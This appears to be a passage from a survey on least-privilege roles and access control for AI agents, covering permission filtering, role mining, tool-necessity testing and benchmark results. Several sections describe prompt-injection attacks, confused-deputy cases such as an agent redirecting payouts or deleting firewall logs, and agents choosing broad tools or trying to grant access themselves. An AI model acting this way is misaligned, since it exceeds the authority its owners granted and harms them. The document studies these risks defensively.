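Documents need a different method. Many agents search them through a vector index, which stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system converts the agent's question into a similar list, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds their text to the model's input. One index may contain product manuals, contracts and personnel files, so an agent allowed to search it could read all of them. To prevent this, the system can label each passage with the roles that may read it and search only the passages open to the agent's role.

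This filtering has to happen before any text reaches the model. Once the model has read a personnel file, it can paraphrase the contents in its answer or include them in the arguments of a later call, even if told to keep them secret. A forbidden document could also contain an injected instruction.

Filtering before the search ranks the passages is safer still. Suppose the search picks the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones. If all ten come from personnel files, the agent receives nothing, even though a useful product manual ranked eleventh. The labels also need to be updated when access to the original documents changes. If someone restricts a contract but the index keeps its old label, the search may still return passages from it, just as an old token may still grant access that has since been revoked.

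### Five requests

Suppose a data analyst role has permission to query orders from the EU, without customers' names, and to search product documents. A code executor role can run code in a sandbox with no connection to the network or the database. Agent *a*₁ is working as the analyst and agent *a*₂ as the executor.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ asks for the date, product and price of last week's EU orders | allow | The role covers the tool, the rows and the columns. |
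| *a*₁ asks for the same orders with customers' names | refuse | The role does not cover the name column. |
| *a*₁ asks for total sales in all regions | allow for the EU only | The database leaves out other regions before adding up, and the reply says so. |
| *a*₁ searches for reports of battery faults | allow for product documents only | The search skips personnel files and contracts in the same index. |
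| *a*₂ runs a script that connects to the orders database | start the script, block the connection | The role permits running code, but the sandbox has no route to the database. |

If the database dropped the other regions without the notice about total sales, *a*₁ could report the EU figure as worldwide sales. A designer who doesn't trust the agent to pass on the notice could have the database refuse the request instead.

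Removing the name column doesn't make the orders anonymous, since a delivery address or a note to the courier may identify the customer. Listing the columns the analyst may read would be safer than listing the one it may not. Controlling the request from *a*₂ depends on the sandbox because a check on the tool call can detect only that the agent is trying to run code. Inspecting the script beforehand could catch an obvious connection attempt, but could miss one hidden in the code.

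### Control of data after it has been read

The row and column limits do not stop *a*₁ from emailing the orders it has legitimately read. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include permission to send it. Controlling what happens to data after an agent reads it requires information-flow control, in which the system labels data, carries the labels through later processing and checks them before data leaves the system.

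For the analyst, the system could label the query's result "EU orders, internal". A summary based on it would inherit the label. A rule could then let the agent save the summary to the report folder but not email it outside, even if the agent had general permission to send mail. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems of this kind. Fides tracks the confidentiality and trustworthiness of data as the agent works. CaMeL separates planning from data processing and records which values depend on which others, so it can check their origins at each tool call.

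A language model's output is hard to label precisely because a model that has read a confidential table and a public web page may use either in its next sentence, and nobody can reliably tell which from the sentence alone. A cautious system gives everything the model writes the strictest label of anything it has read, but after a few steps this can stop the agent from sending anything. The system therefore needs rules for releasing data, such as allowing the agent to send totals once a named person approves them.

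Another approach is to send tools less data. *ToolMinimize* (2026) intercepts an agent's calls and removes personal data that the tool doesn't need. Its evaluation covers 90 scenarios with simulated models, which vary the calls according to fixed settings, so the results may not carry over to live agents.

Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing a role prevents future reads, but that copies already inside the workflow need their own controls. Nobody can recall information that has reached an outside recipient.

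### A role system for critical infrastructure

Malik and colleagues describe a system close to what role registration would need in practice. It governs more than 20 specialised agents and over 60 "playbooks", fixed procedures that staff have written and tested in advance. The agents and playbooks use more than 30 tools to run network equipment in hundreds of data centres.

Each request combines the identity of the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident under investigation. The agent may do only what all three permit:

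effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ limits of the context.

An agent therefore cannot use its role to exceed the authority of the person it works for. This makes the confused-deputy problem less severe than in a system that checks only the agent.

A request then passes through five layers, any of which can reject it. The first three check access to the platform, the tool and the function, so an agent might be able to look up a device but not change its settings. The fourth compares the call's arguments with permitted or forbidden patterns. The fifth checks conditions such as whether an incident is open and whether the agent has stayed within a limit of ten devices. Malik and colleagues consider the argument layer essential because an agent with an unrestricted right to query devices could map the entire network.

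The team that owns each tool defines that tool's basic roles in a text file and reviews every change. Other teams can combine these into cross-tool roles. The example cross-tool role for network operations includes a reader role for the network map with one extra function, a viewer role for devices, and a reader role for the workflow system. For the network map, the cross-tool role permits only data-centre names that begin with `dc1-`, `dc2-` or `dc3-`.

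Combined roles inherit any permissions that tool teams later add to the basic roles, so a small change to a reader role could spread widely. Permission ceilings limit this by setting a maximum that an agent cannot exceed, whatever its roles inherit.

Patterns can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. One example policy forbids environments whose names match `prod-.*`, which blocks "prod-east" but not "production-east". The data-centre rule is safer because it lists the names the role permits and refuses all others. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot express every restriction that depends on meaning. They also note that the person behind a request needs an active session, which is inconvenient when incidents happen at night.

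Agents cannot change the core platform or the network devices directly. An agent that identifies a repair passes it to a playbook, which may have narrow write permission. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that process.

Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes in eight months of use, and the system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that they detected. This is encouraging evidence that such a scheme can work at a large company. It is weaker evidence that the scheme resists attack, because they don't report any deliberate attempt to break it, and a harmful change that the policy permitted would not count as unauthorised. The result was also easier to achieve because the agents couldn't write directly to the most sensitive equipment.

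Ganie's industrial system, by comparison, gives roles to people. An administrator can manage the platform, a user can build and run agents, and a client can only view or use the results. These roles control who may use an agent, but the agent has no separate role to restrict it if it goes wrong while serving an authorised user.

In Ganie's tests, the role check blocked 44 of 50 unauthorised requests, and adding a second login step raised this to 49. It is unclear why a working role check would let any unauthorised requests through. The second login step also appeared to cut successful prompt injections from 6 in 30 to 1 in 30, though how a user logs in does not change the text of an injection.

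A more basic problem is that Ganie's formula for assigning roles adds up the risk of the permissions a role does *not* include, then gives each user the role with the smallest total. If the administrator role includes every permission, its total is zero, so the formula makes everyone an administrator.

### How a correct policy can get lost in translation

People approve a policy in different terms from those computers use to enforce it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The system records the content and the recipient correctly, but then issues the agent a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone, so the agent can send the summary to Bob even though every component has worked as designed.

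They state the requirement formally. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let *E*(*M*(*P*)) be all the effects those controls allow, and let *α* translate these effects into the policy's own terms. If ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, then

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The approved policy must therefore permit every effect the controls allow. The controls allow mail to Bob but the policy doesn't, so the translation fails. Controls that block some permitted work still meet this condition, though they make the agent less useful. The analyst role would fail it if the system turned "EU orders without names" into a database account that can read the whole orders table.

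The sample server in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* checks whether the agent's token contains the required permission, such as `data:read`, but not which data the agent wants. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that this problem comes from the design of OAuth, the standard most web services use to grant access to other programs. OAuth permissions, known as scopes, cover a type of operation but not the particular operation a task needs. Narrower scopes don't fully solve this, because the right argument for an API call may depend on the user's task or on another service's reply.

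In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connected services with the functions the two assistants offered, and found that six connections requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection only let users read messages, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting them. Those permissions allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Permission names can also be misleading. In Outlook, `Mail.Read` is not a subset of `Mail.ReadWrite`, even though it looks like one.

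A computer can check Zhou and Zhang's condition if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a suitably simple formal language. The translation *α* must never leave out a possible effect, and the agent must have no way around the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract", a list of what it may read, send and change. The contract would need updating whenever the tool changes, because a tool that begins forwarding data to another company may keep the same name and arguments while its effects no longer fit the policy.

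### Latency and wrongly refused requests

Checking a fixed rule is fast. Malik and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 milliseconds per check, with 99% of checks finishing within 8.1 milliseconds. In Ganie's system, the role check raised the average response time from 32 to 41 milliseconds.

MiniScope also uses an optimisation program to find the minimal set of permissions a plan needs, although *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether this set is unique. For tasks across several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Asking a language model to choose the permissions instead took the total to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more per request. These times exclude the wait for the user, which could easily be the largest delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users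 had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

| System | Added time | Legitimate work refused | Need for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 3.2 ms per check | 0.3% | no figure |
| Ganie | 9 ms per request | no figure | no figure |
| MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.32 s per task | no figure | 18–60% of requests, simulated |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | no figure | no direct figure; task success held up | 6% of policy updates |

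Malik and colleagues report 450 agent operations a day, so a 0.3% rate of wrong refusals means one or two daily. That seems tolerable when an engineer can step in, but Malik and colleagues don't explain how they identified the wrong refusals, and some may have gone unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% without a notable loss of completed tasks. In this test, every request for more permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Without later changes, the first policy reduced the share to 2.5%. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the share from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop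 misuse of actions the task permits.

*Beyond OAuth* reports that its own system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call in its benchmark. The benchmark covers a limited range of tasks, so PAuth could still refuse legitimate work in practice.

The time per check matters more as agents make more calls. At Microsoft's average speed, the checks for a job with 200 tool calls would take about 0.6 seconds in total. Surapani and colleagues expect that a fuller check, covering the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, the checks for the same job would take 20 seconds. This may tempt developers to reuse earlier answers, which would bring back the stale approvals that checking every request is meant to prevent.

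## How should roles be drawn up, and how narrow can they be?

Before an enforcement point can apply a role, someone has to decide which permissions the role contains, which security engineers call role engineering. This work is costly even when the roles are for human staff. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (Frank, Buhmann and Basin, 2012) names moving to roles, and redesigning them after events such as mergers, as the most expensive aspects of role-based access control. Roles for AI agents are harder to define because an agent may use different tools each time it does the same job.

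### Job descriptions and permission records

Engineers can design roles from the top down, starting with what the organisation does. For a sales analyst, they would list the permissions needed for each task in the job description, such as preparing a weekly report. These roles make sense to the people who assign them, but the method is laborious in companies with many business processes, according to *Constrained Role Mining* (2012).

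Role mining works from the bottom up. A program takes a record of who holds which permission and searches for a small set of roles that reproduces it. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) includes the standard formal statement. With agents in place of users, the program receives a set of agents *A*, a set of permissions *P*, a relation *X* ⊆ *A* × *P* that records the permissions each agent holds, and a maximum number of roles. It must find roles and assignments *AA* and *PA* such that

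(*a*, *p*) ∈ *X* if and only if some role *r* has (*a*, *r*) ∈ *AA* and (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA*.

Suppose four agents prepare sales reports. All of them can read the sales table and write to the report folder, and one can also send email because of a project that ended last year. A program that must create roles matching the recorded permissions exactly has to put the email permission in some role. Frank and colleagues warn that old mistakes are likely to pass into the new system this way. Their method assumes the recorded permissions came from an unknown set of roles plus some exceptions, and estimates the most probable roles. It can flag the email permission as a likely exception, but a person has to determine whether the exception is deliberate.

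If administrators give each exception its own role, the number of roles can become unmanageable. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, warned that a large organisation might need thousands of roles if permissions depend on changing conditions such as the time of day. Ten job functions, four regions and three levels of data sensitivity make 120 combinations, and distinguishing working hours from other hours doubles that to 240. The federal guide by Hu and colleagues, quoted in Open Measure's *Role Explosion (Dictionary Entry)*, gives the example of medical records that only staff with recent privacy training may open. It is simpler to keep one role for the job and have the enforcement point check the training date as an attribute.

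The same remedy suits agents. An administrator who creates a new role for every agent has gone back to writing individual lists of permissions.

### Why past use is a poor guide

Role mining needs a record of past use, and a new agent has none. If its owner gave it broad access for a month to build one, that would create the risk the role is meant to limit. The record would also show only which tools the agent used, which may differ from the ones it needed.

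*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an operations assistant that has 47 tools for a terminal, cloud storage, issue tracking, team messaging and email. The paper classes 21 of the tools as high-risk, meaning they can cause irreversible effects or send data out. The assistant often has to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With every tool available, it searched the logs through the terminal in 31% of runs, so a method based on how often tools are used would keep the terminal. When Luo and colleagues removed the terminal, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage and still finished the task.

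Access that an agent rarely uses can still be essential. An agent may need a tax table only once a year, but it cannot prepare the annual accounts without it.

### Measuring need by removing tools

PRISM, the system that Luo and colleagues built, treats the need for a tool as something to test by experiment. It runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and resets the sandbox before each run. By making a tool available in some runs and not in others, it can estimate how much the tool contributes to success. The necessity of tool *t*ⱼ for task *τ*, when the agent also has the tools in *S*, is

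*N*(*t*ⱼ | *τ*, *S*) = Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*ₛ = 1, *m*ⱼ = 1), *τ*] − Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*ₛ = 1, *m*ⱼ = 0), *τ*].

Here *Y* = 1 means that the agent completes the task, and *m* is 1 for an available tool and 0 for a removed one. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the availability instead of observing which tools the agent uses. For the bug report, removing the tool that reads cloud files lowered the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, a necessity of 0.88. Removing the tool that creates issues lowered it to 0.08. Removing the terminal, the tool for deleting cloud files or the tool for sending email made no measurable difference.

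A tool's necessity depends on which other tools are available. If an agent can read a file with either of two tools, each has a necessity of zero while the other remains, but removing both makes the task impossible. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a similar test for coding agents, which removes individual permissions and compares the results with those from a full sandbox. Anyone who uses such a test to write a role should run the agent again with all the apparently unnecessary permissions removed together.

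Testing every combination of tools is impractical, since 47 tools can be combined in about 140 trillion ways. Luo and colleagues therefore test a sample and train a model to predict the results for the rest. They favour combinations where the prediction is uncertain, where many high-risk tools are available and where the agent has few tools overall. They also build in the assumption that extra tools never reduce success, although they acknowledge that agents sometimes do worse with more tools.

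With 512 sandbox runs per benchmark, the model correctly judged whether tools were needed in 88.7% of cases where one or two tools were missing. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when only 20–40% of the tools remained. The lower figure is the better guide to PRISM's reliability, because its finished roles keep only about 22% of the tools. On these small sets, accuracy was 55.4% for counting calls and 64.9% for asking the agent's own language model which tools it needed.

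### Choosing the number of roles

Giving every task its own minimal set of tools would leave administrators with too many sets to review, so PRISM groups tasks that can share a role. With too few roles, unrelated tasks share one, and either some of them fail or the role accumulates permissions. Beyond a certain number, extra roles bring little improvement.

Luo and colleagues describe this trade-off with two quantities. The distortion *D* is the average predicted chance that a task fails with its role's tools. The rate *R* is the entropy of the roles in bits, which measures how finely they divide the tasks. PRISM varies the weight given to task success, plots the resulting curve and picks the point where it bends most sharply, which is where

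|*R*″(*D*)| / (1 + *R*′(*D*)²)^(3/2)

is largest. The number of roles is then *k* = 2^*R*. Four equally common roles, for example, have an entropy of 2 bits, and 2² = 4. In the experiments the method settled on an average of 6.7 roles.

The data only partly determine the number of roles, though Luo and colleagues present this method as leaving the choice to the data. The sharpest bend of a curve depends on the scales of its axes, so measuring entropy in another unit could move the bend. A person also sets the penalties for extra tools and for high-risk tools.

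The grouping relies on logs of completed runs, which do not exist when a new task arrives. A separate program, the router, therefore assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description. When the router is unsure, the agent receives only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and the user must confirm any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. The router chose the right role 94.6% of the time, and perfect choices would have raised task success by only 0.8 percentage points.

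### Blast radius

Two roles with the same number of tools can expose a company to very different damage. An attacker who controls one tool's output may be able to steer the agent into using others, so the possible damage also depends on which tools connect. PRISM measures this with the blast radius, the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach after compromising one tool in an agent's set.

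To calculate it, PRISM draws a graph of the tools. It adds a link from one tool to another if the output of one has the right type to serve as a required input of the other. It also adds a link if text from one tool's output often reappears in the other's input, as a password might. Let *H* be the set of high-risk tools, *m* the tools that the role allows, and Reach(*e*, *m*) everything an attacker can reach from entry tool *e* by following links between allowed tools. Then

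BR(*m*, *e*) = |Reach(*e*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|.

PRISM assumes that the attacker will pick the best entry tool, and looks for the role that minimises the damage in that case:

choose *m* to minimise the largest BR(*m*, *e*) over all allowed *e*,

subject to a minimum average success rate on the role's tasks.

Under the operations assistant's final role, an attacker who plants instructions in a deployment log can reach only one of the 21 high-risk tools, the one that creates issues. The blast radius is therefore 1/21, or about 5%. PRISM also offered four alternative roles for an administrator to consider. One of them replaces creating an issue with commenting on one, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the task almost always fails if the assistant can't create an issue.

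The measure counts every high-risk tool equally, so sending a message weighs as much as deleting a database. It can also miss connections. In a check of 200 combinations of role and entry tool, the graph contained 93.8% of the tools that the attack reached, but missed seven cases in which the agent passed on a credential in ordinary language.

### How PRISM compares with other methods

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, all simulations. They compared it with full access and six other methods. RoleMiner and GNRM mine roles from records of past calls, and GNRM is designed to tolerate errors in those records. A filter built from ToolEmu, one of the benchmarks, disables tools it classifies as risky, and GuardAgent checks actions as the agent works. CaMeL tracks where data came from, and Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, applies rules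 to tool calls.

| Method | Task success | Tools per role or session | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| GNRM | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| ToolEmu filter | 70.9% | 17.4 | 44.9% |
| GuardAgent | 75.8% | 16.1 | 39.2% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM's roles gave agents 78.3% fewer tools than full access did, and the small drop in task success was not statistically significant. The role-mining methods RoleMiner and GNRM removed tools that tasks needed and kept dangerous ones that agents used often, which supports the case against basing roles on past use.

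PRISM's advantage over Progent is less certain. Blast radius doesn't account for limits on a tool's arguments, which are Progent's main strength. On 486 prompt injections, agents took at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases with PRISM, 20.5% with Progent and 58.2% with full access. Shi and colleagues reported a much lower figure for Progent, but they counted only attacks that achieved their goal. Luo and colleagues also wrote their own policies for the comparison.

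The results are also averages over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released in 2024. A newer model might finish a task without a tool that these models needed, so an owner who changes an agent's model should measure necessity again. On ToolEmu, which has the most tools and the highest share of risky ones, PRISM's success rate fell to 71.3% and its blast radius rose to 23.6%, so PRISM may do worse in large real deployments than it did on average in these tests.

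### The plan determines what the agent needs

Taking away the terminal worked because the agent found another plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with this choice. Let Π(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* well enough, *A*(*π*) the permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* the permissions the agent already has. The agent should

choose *π* in Π(*g*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*.

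In the report example, a plan that uses the hosted service has to send the records out, but the task doesn't require sending them. MiniScope wouldn't remove the permission to send them, because it starts from a given plan. If no plan fits within *G*, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the goal.

Agents do not reliably choose narrow tools on their own, even when those would suffice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each of which could be completed with any one of three narrow tools or three broad ones. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in fewer than 10%. Temporary failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but in another 35 it switched to a broad tool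 after trying two narrow ones.

Telling agents how much privilege each tool carries makes them somewhat less likely to use broad tools unnecessarily. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports a test of eight models on the same tasks. Adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description reduced unnecessary use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the best model's rate of safe completion from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, almost half of the tasks were either unfinished or completed with a risky tool, so labels cannot replace enforcement.

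Sometimes no single permission is the narrowest. To read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, an agent can use either a permission that covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither permission contains the other, and the better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about altered data or leaked data.

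*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, have several minimal sets of permissions, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. These tasks come from the companies' permission tables, so the rates for real agents may differ. The author of a role sometimes has to decide which risk matters more, because an optimisation program can't settle that alone.

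### The case against standing roles

A standing role gives an agent the same permissions for every task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies accepted this for employees only because nobody could reset a person's permissions for each task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and select the permissions in a fraction of a second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. NIST lists broad role-based permissions as one of the persistent problems it expects agents to make worse.

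Some advocates have products to sell. Apelblat, who runs the agent security company Token Security, proposes in *The role of intent in securing AI agents* that permissions be switched on only when an agent's declared purpose and circumstances match approved limits. In one example, two agents use the same cloud interface, one to observe and one to make changes, but two ordinary roles could separate them. The article is more persuasive about permissions that outlast their purpose, such as access that was granted to investigate an outage and remains after the outage ends. But a declared purpose is weak evidence if the agent itself declares it, because a hijacked agent can declare whatever suits the attacker.

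In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, gives a more concrete example. An employee, Emily, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant receives authority to submit one request, for her account and that dashboard, and the authority expires if unused. Emily then mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the assistant to grant the access itself. The assistant tries, but the application blocks it. Vuppala had seen a test agent try the same shortcut without being asked.

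Vuppala advises delegating a task rather than a role. But the refusal depends on a rule that the assistant's connection can never change permissions, whatever the task, and that rule functions as a role.

### Roles as ceilings

The usual reply to the case against standing roles is to keep the role as an upper limit and issue a narrower task grant beneath it:

effective permissions = registered role ∩ task grant.

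Several designs prevent a misleading request from extending an agent's role, though the request can still lead to the wrong permissions being chosen within it. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the system interprets the user's request and authorises only the part that fixed policies permit. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent's role, which states its purpose, as trusted, along with the organisation's policies and the developer's configuration. It treats the user's request as untrusted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) combines two sets of limits by keeping only the resources, actions and data that both allow, and every prohibition from either.

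Noyan tested roles and task grants on 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each department had one role. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, read each task's description and predicted which permissions the task needed. Noyan then measured how much access each limit removed from an agent with all 15 permissions, counting the riskiest permissions three times and the intermediate ones twice. The results below are for the other 100 tasks.

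| Limit | Weighted access removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task grant only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Task grants removed far more access than roles did, but they also denied a needed permission in about a fifth of the tasks. Removing a permission improves the score on this measure even when the task needs it. Before the experiment, Noyan set a deployment standard that required a version to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

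The test also showed no benefit from a ceiling when nobody had manipulated the task description. Adding the role to the task grants removed only 0.2 percentage points more access, and the tasks needed both of the permissions it removed. But a ceiling matters most when someone has manipulated the description, and the test didn't include such cases. Noyan expects the model to grant too much in them, and the role would then limit the damage.

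Noyan's roles were also very broad. The Engineering and Security roles each carried 26 of the 31 possible risk points, which helps explain why they removed little. PRISM's roles, which follow groups of similar tasks instead of departments, removed 78.3% of tools in a different test with different scoring. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the weakness in Noyan's roles came from their breadth. Registering an agent as "weekly sales reporter" would protect a market more than registering it as "sales department".

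Better models may not solve the problem of choosing task grants. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often chose or used more authority than a task required. Precise grants also require precise requests, so users would have to get used to spelling out what they want. The benchmark for PAuth, the task-based system in *Beyond OAuth*, includes vague tasks alongside clearer rewritten versions, and PAuth is supposed to block the calls that the vague wording leaves open.

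### Temporary permissions within a role

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a way to narrow access without predicting everything an agent will need. Its example is a coding assistant whose GitHub credential gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, but its next task may be to fix a program, which requires write permission.

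One design gives the agent a small permanent set of permissions and lets it borrow more within an "envelope" set by its owner. A registered role could serve as the envelope. Each loan expires, and more powerful permissions expire sooner. For example, the agent can borrow permission to read for 60 minutes at a time and permission to write for 20. An absolute ceiling also forbids dangerous combinations, such as a single session that includes untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something.

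Borrowing uses up a budget. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

*s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions), with *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. An agent that has read public issues has taken in untrusted input, one of the three forbidden elements, so *φ* = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write as well adds a second element, which raises *s* to 3 and the cost to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units.

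The agent can see these prices while it plans. In a simulated repair, an agent that reads first and then borrows write access for only six minutes spends 93 units, while one that borrows both permissions for 20 minutes at the start spends 240. In a simulated attack, the budget limits how many private repositories a hijacked agent can hold open, and the ceiling prevents it from publishing their contents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it with real agents, which may ignore the prices.

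The budget also reduces how often a person has to approve something, which matters because people tend to say yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. A very narrow role that generates constant requests could therefore provide little more protection than a broad one.

If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues leave the decision to the owner because frequent borrowing shows that the work requires the permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. For example, an agent that deploys software every day may need write access for ten minutes each morning but has no reason to keep it overnight.

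## What harm can an agent still do within its role, alone or with other agents?

Even an agent with a narrow role can cause harm using the permissions its work requires. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, has to be able to send money. The enforcement point can confirm that the agent may use the payment tool, but it usually can't tell whether the company wanted a particular payment. Several agents can also each stay within their own roles while together doing something that no single role permits.

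### Permitted actions for the wrong person

The confused deputy problem is much older than AI agents. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and this permission also let it change the billing file in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, so a user who had no permission to change the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by naming that file as the destination.

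*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adapts the definition to AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses resource *s* for user *u* although

(*u*, *s*) ∉ *R* and (agent, *s*) ∈ *R*.

For example, an employee asks an assistant to list everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the assistant can, because it does administrative work there. If it answers, the employee has in effect used the assistant's permission.

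The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a more damaging case. An organisation has a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments through it. These actions are logged as the procurement agent's, so they look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

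A narrower role would have helped, since the agent probably didn't need to rewrite contracts. But an agent that approves purchases must be able to approve some payments, and the attacker could still misuse that permission.

In another scenario from the same guidance, an agent installs security patches and can write anywhere on the organisation's computers. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The system that Malik and colleagues describe at Microsoft would prevent this, and would also protect the salaries, because it limits an agent to actions that the requester is also allowed to take.

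Checking both the manager's and the agent's permissions would not stop the attacker in the procurement case if an authorised manager had started the task. Both are allowed to approve payments, so the request would pass even though the payment serves the attacker.

### Permitted actions for the wrong purpose

The enforcement point has to examine a payment's details to catch one that serves the wrong purpose. Mellafe Zuvic showed this with a simulated merchant whose agent, influenced by an attacker, tries to redirect the merchant's income to the attacker's account. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, carried out the change by default because the agent had the tool and the account number was in the right format. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the change because the account was not on a list the operator had verified.

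ScopeGate also caps payments and refuses any call that no rule covers. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could see why each earlier attempt had failed. The operator has to write the list without help from any model, because an attacker who can influence the model could then influence the list.

A list of approved payout accounts works well because a merchant has only a few, but nobody can list in advance which customers will deserve a refund. If an attacker persuades a support agent to refund a genuine order that arrived undamaged, and the amount is below the cap, the refund passes every check. Someone has to judge whether the claim is true, and companies use agents partly to avoid paying people to do that.

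### How often models misuse their permissions

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how well models resist misuse when nothing outside the model stops them. Their test environment, GrantBox, gives agents 122 tools for working with real services, including cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. The researchers generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones worded to sound like a reasonable part of the work. They paired each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 attack cases for each model and setting.

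The two settings were common agent designs. In ReAct, the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. In plan-and-execute, it writes a complete plan before acting. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
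| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

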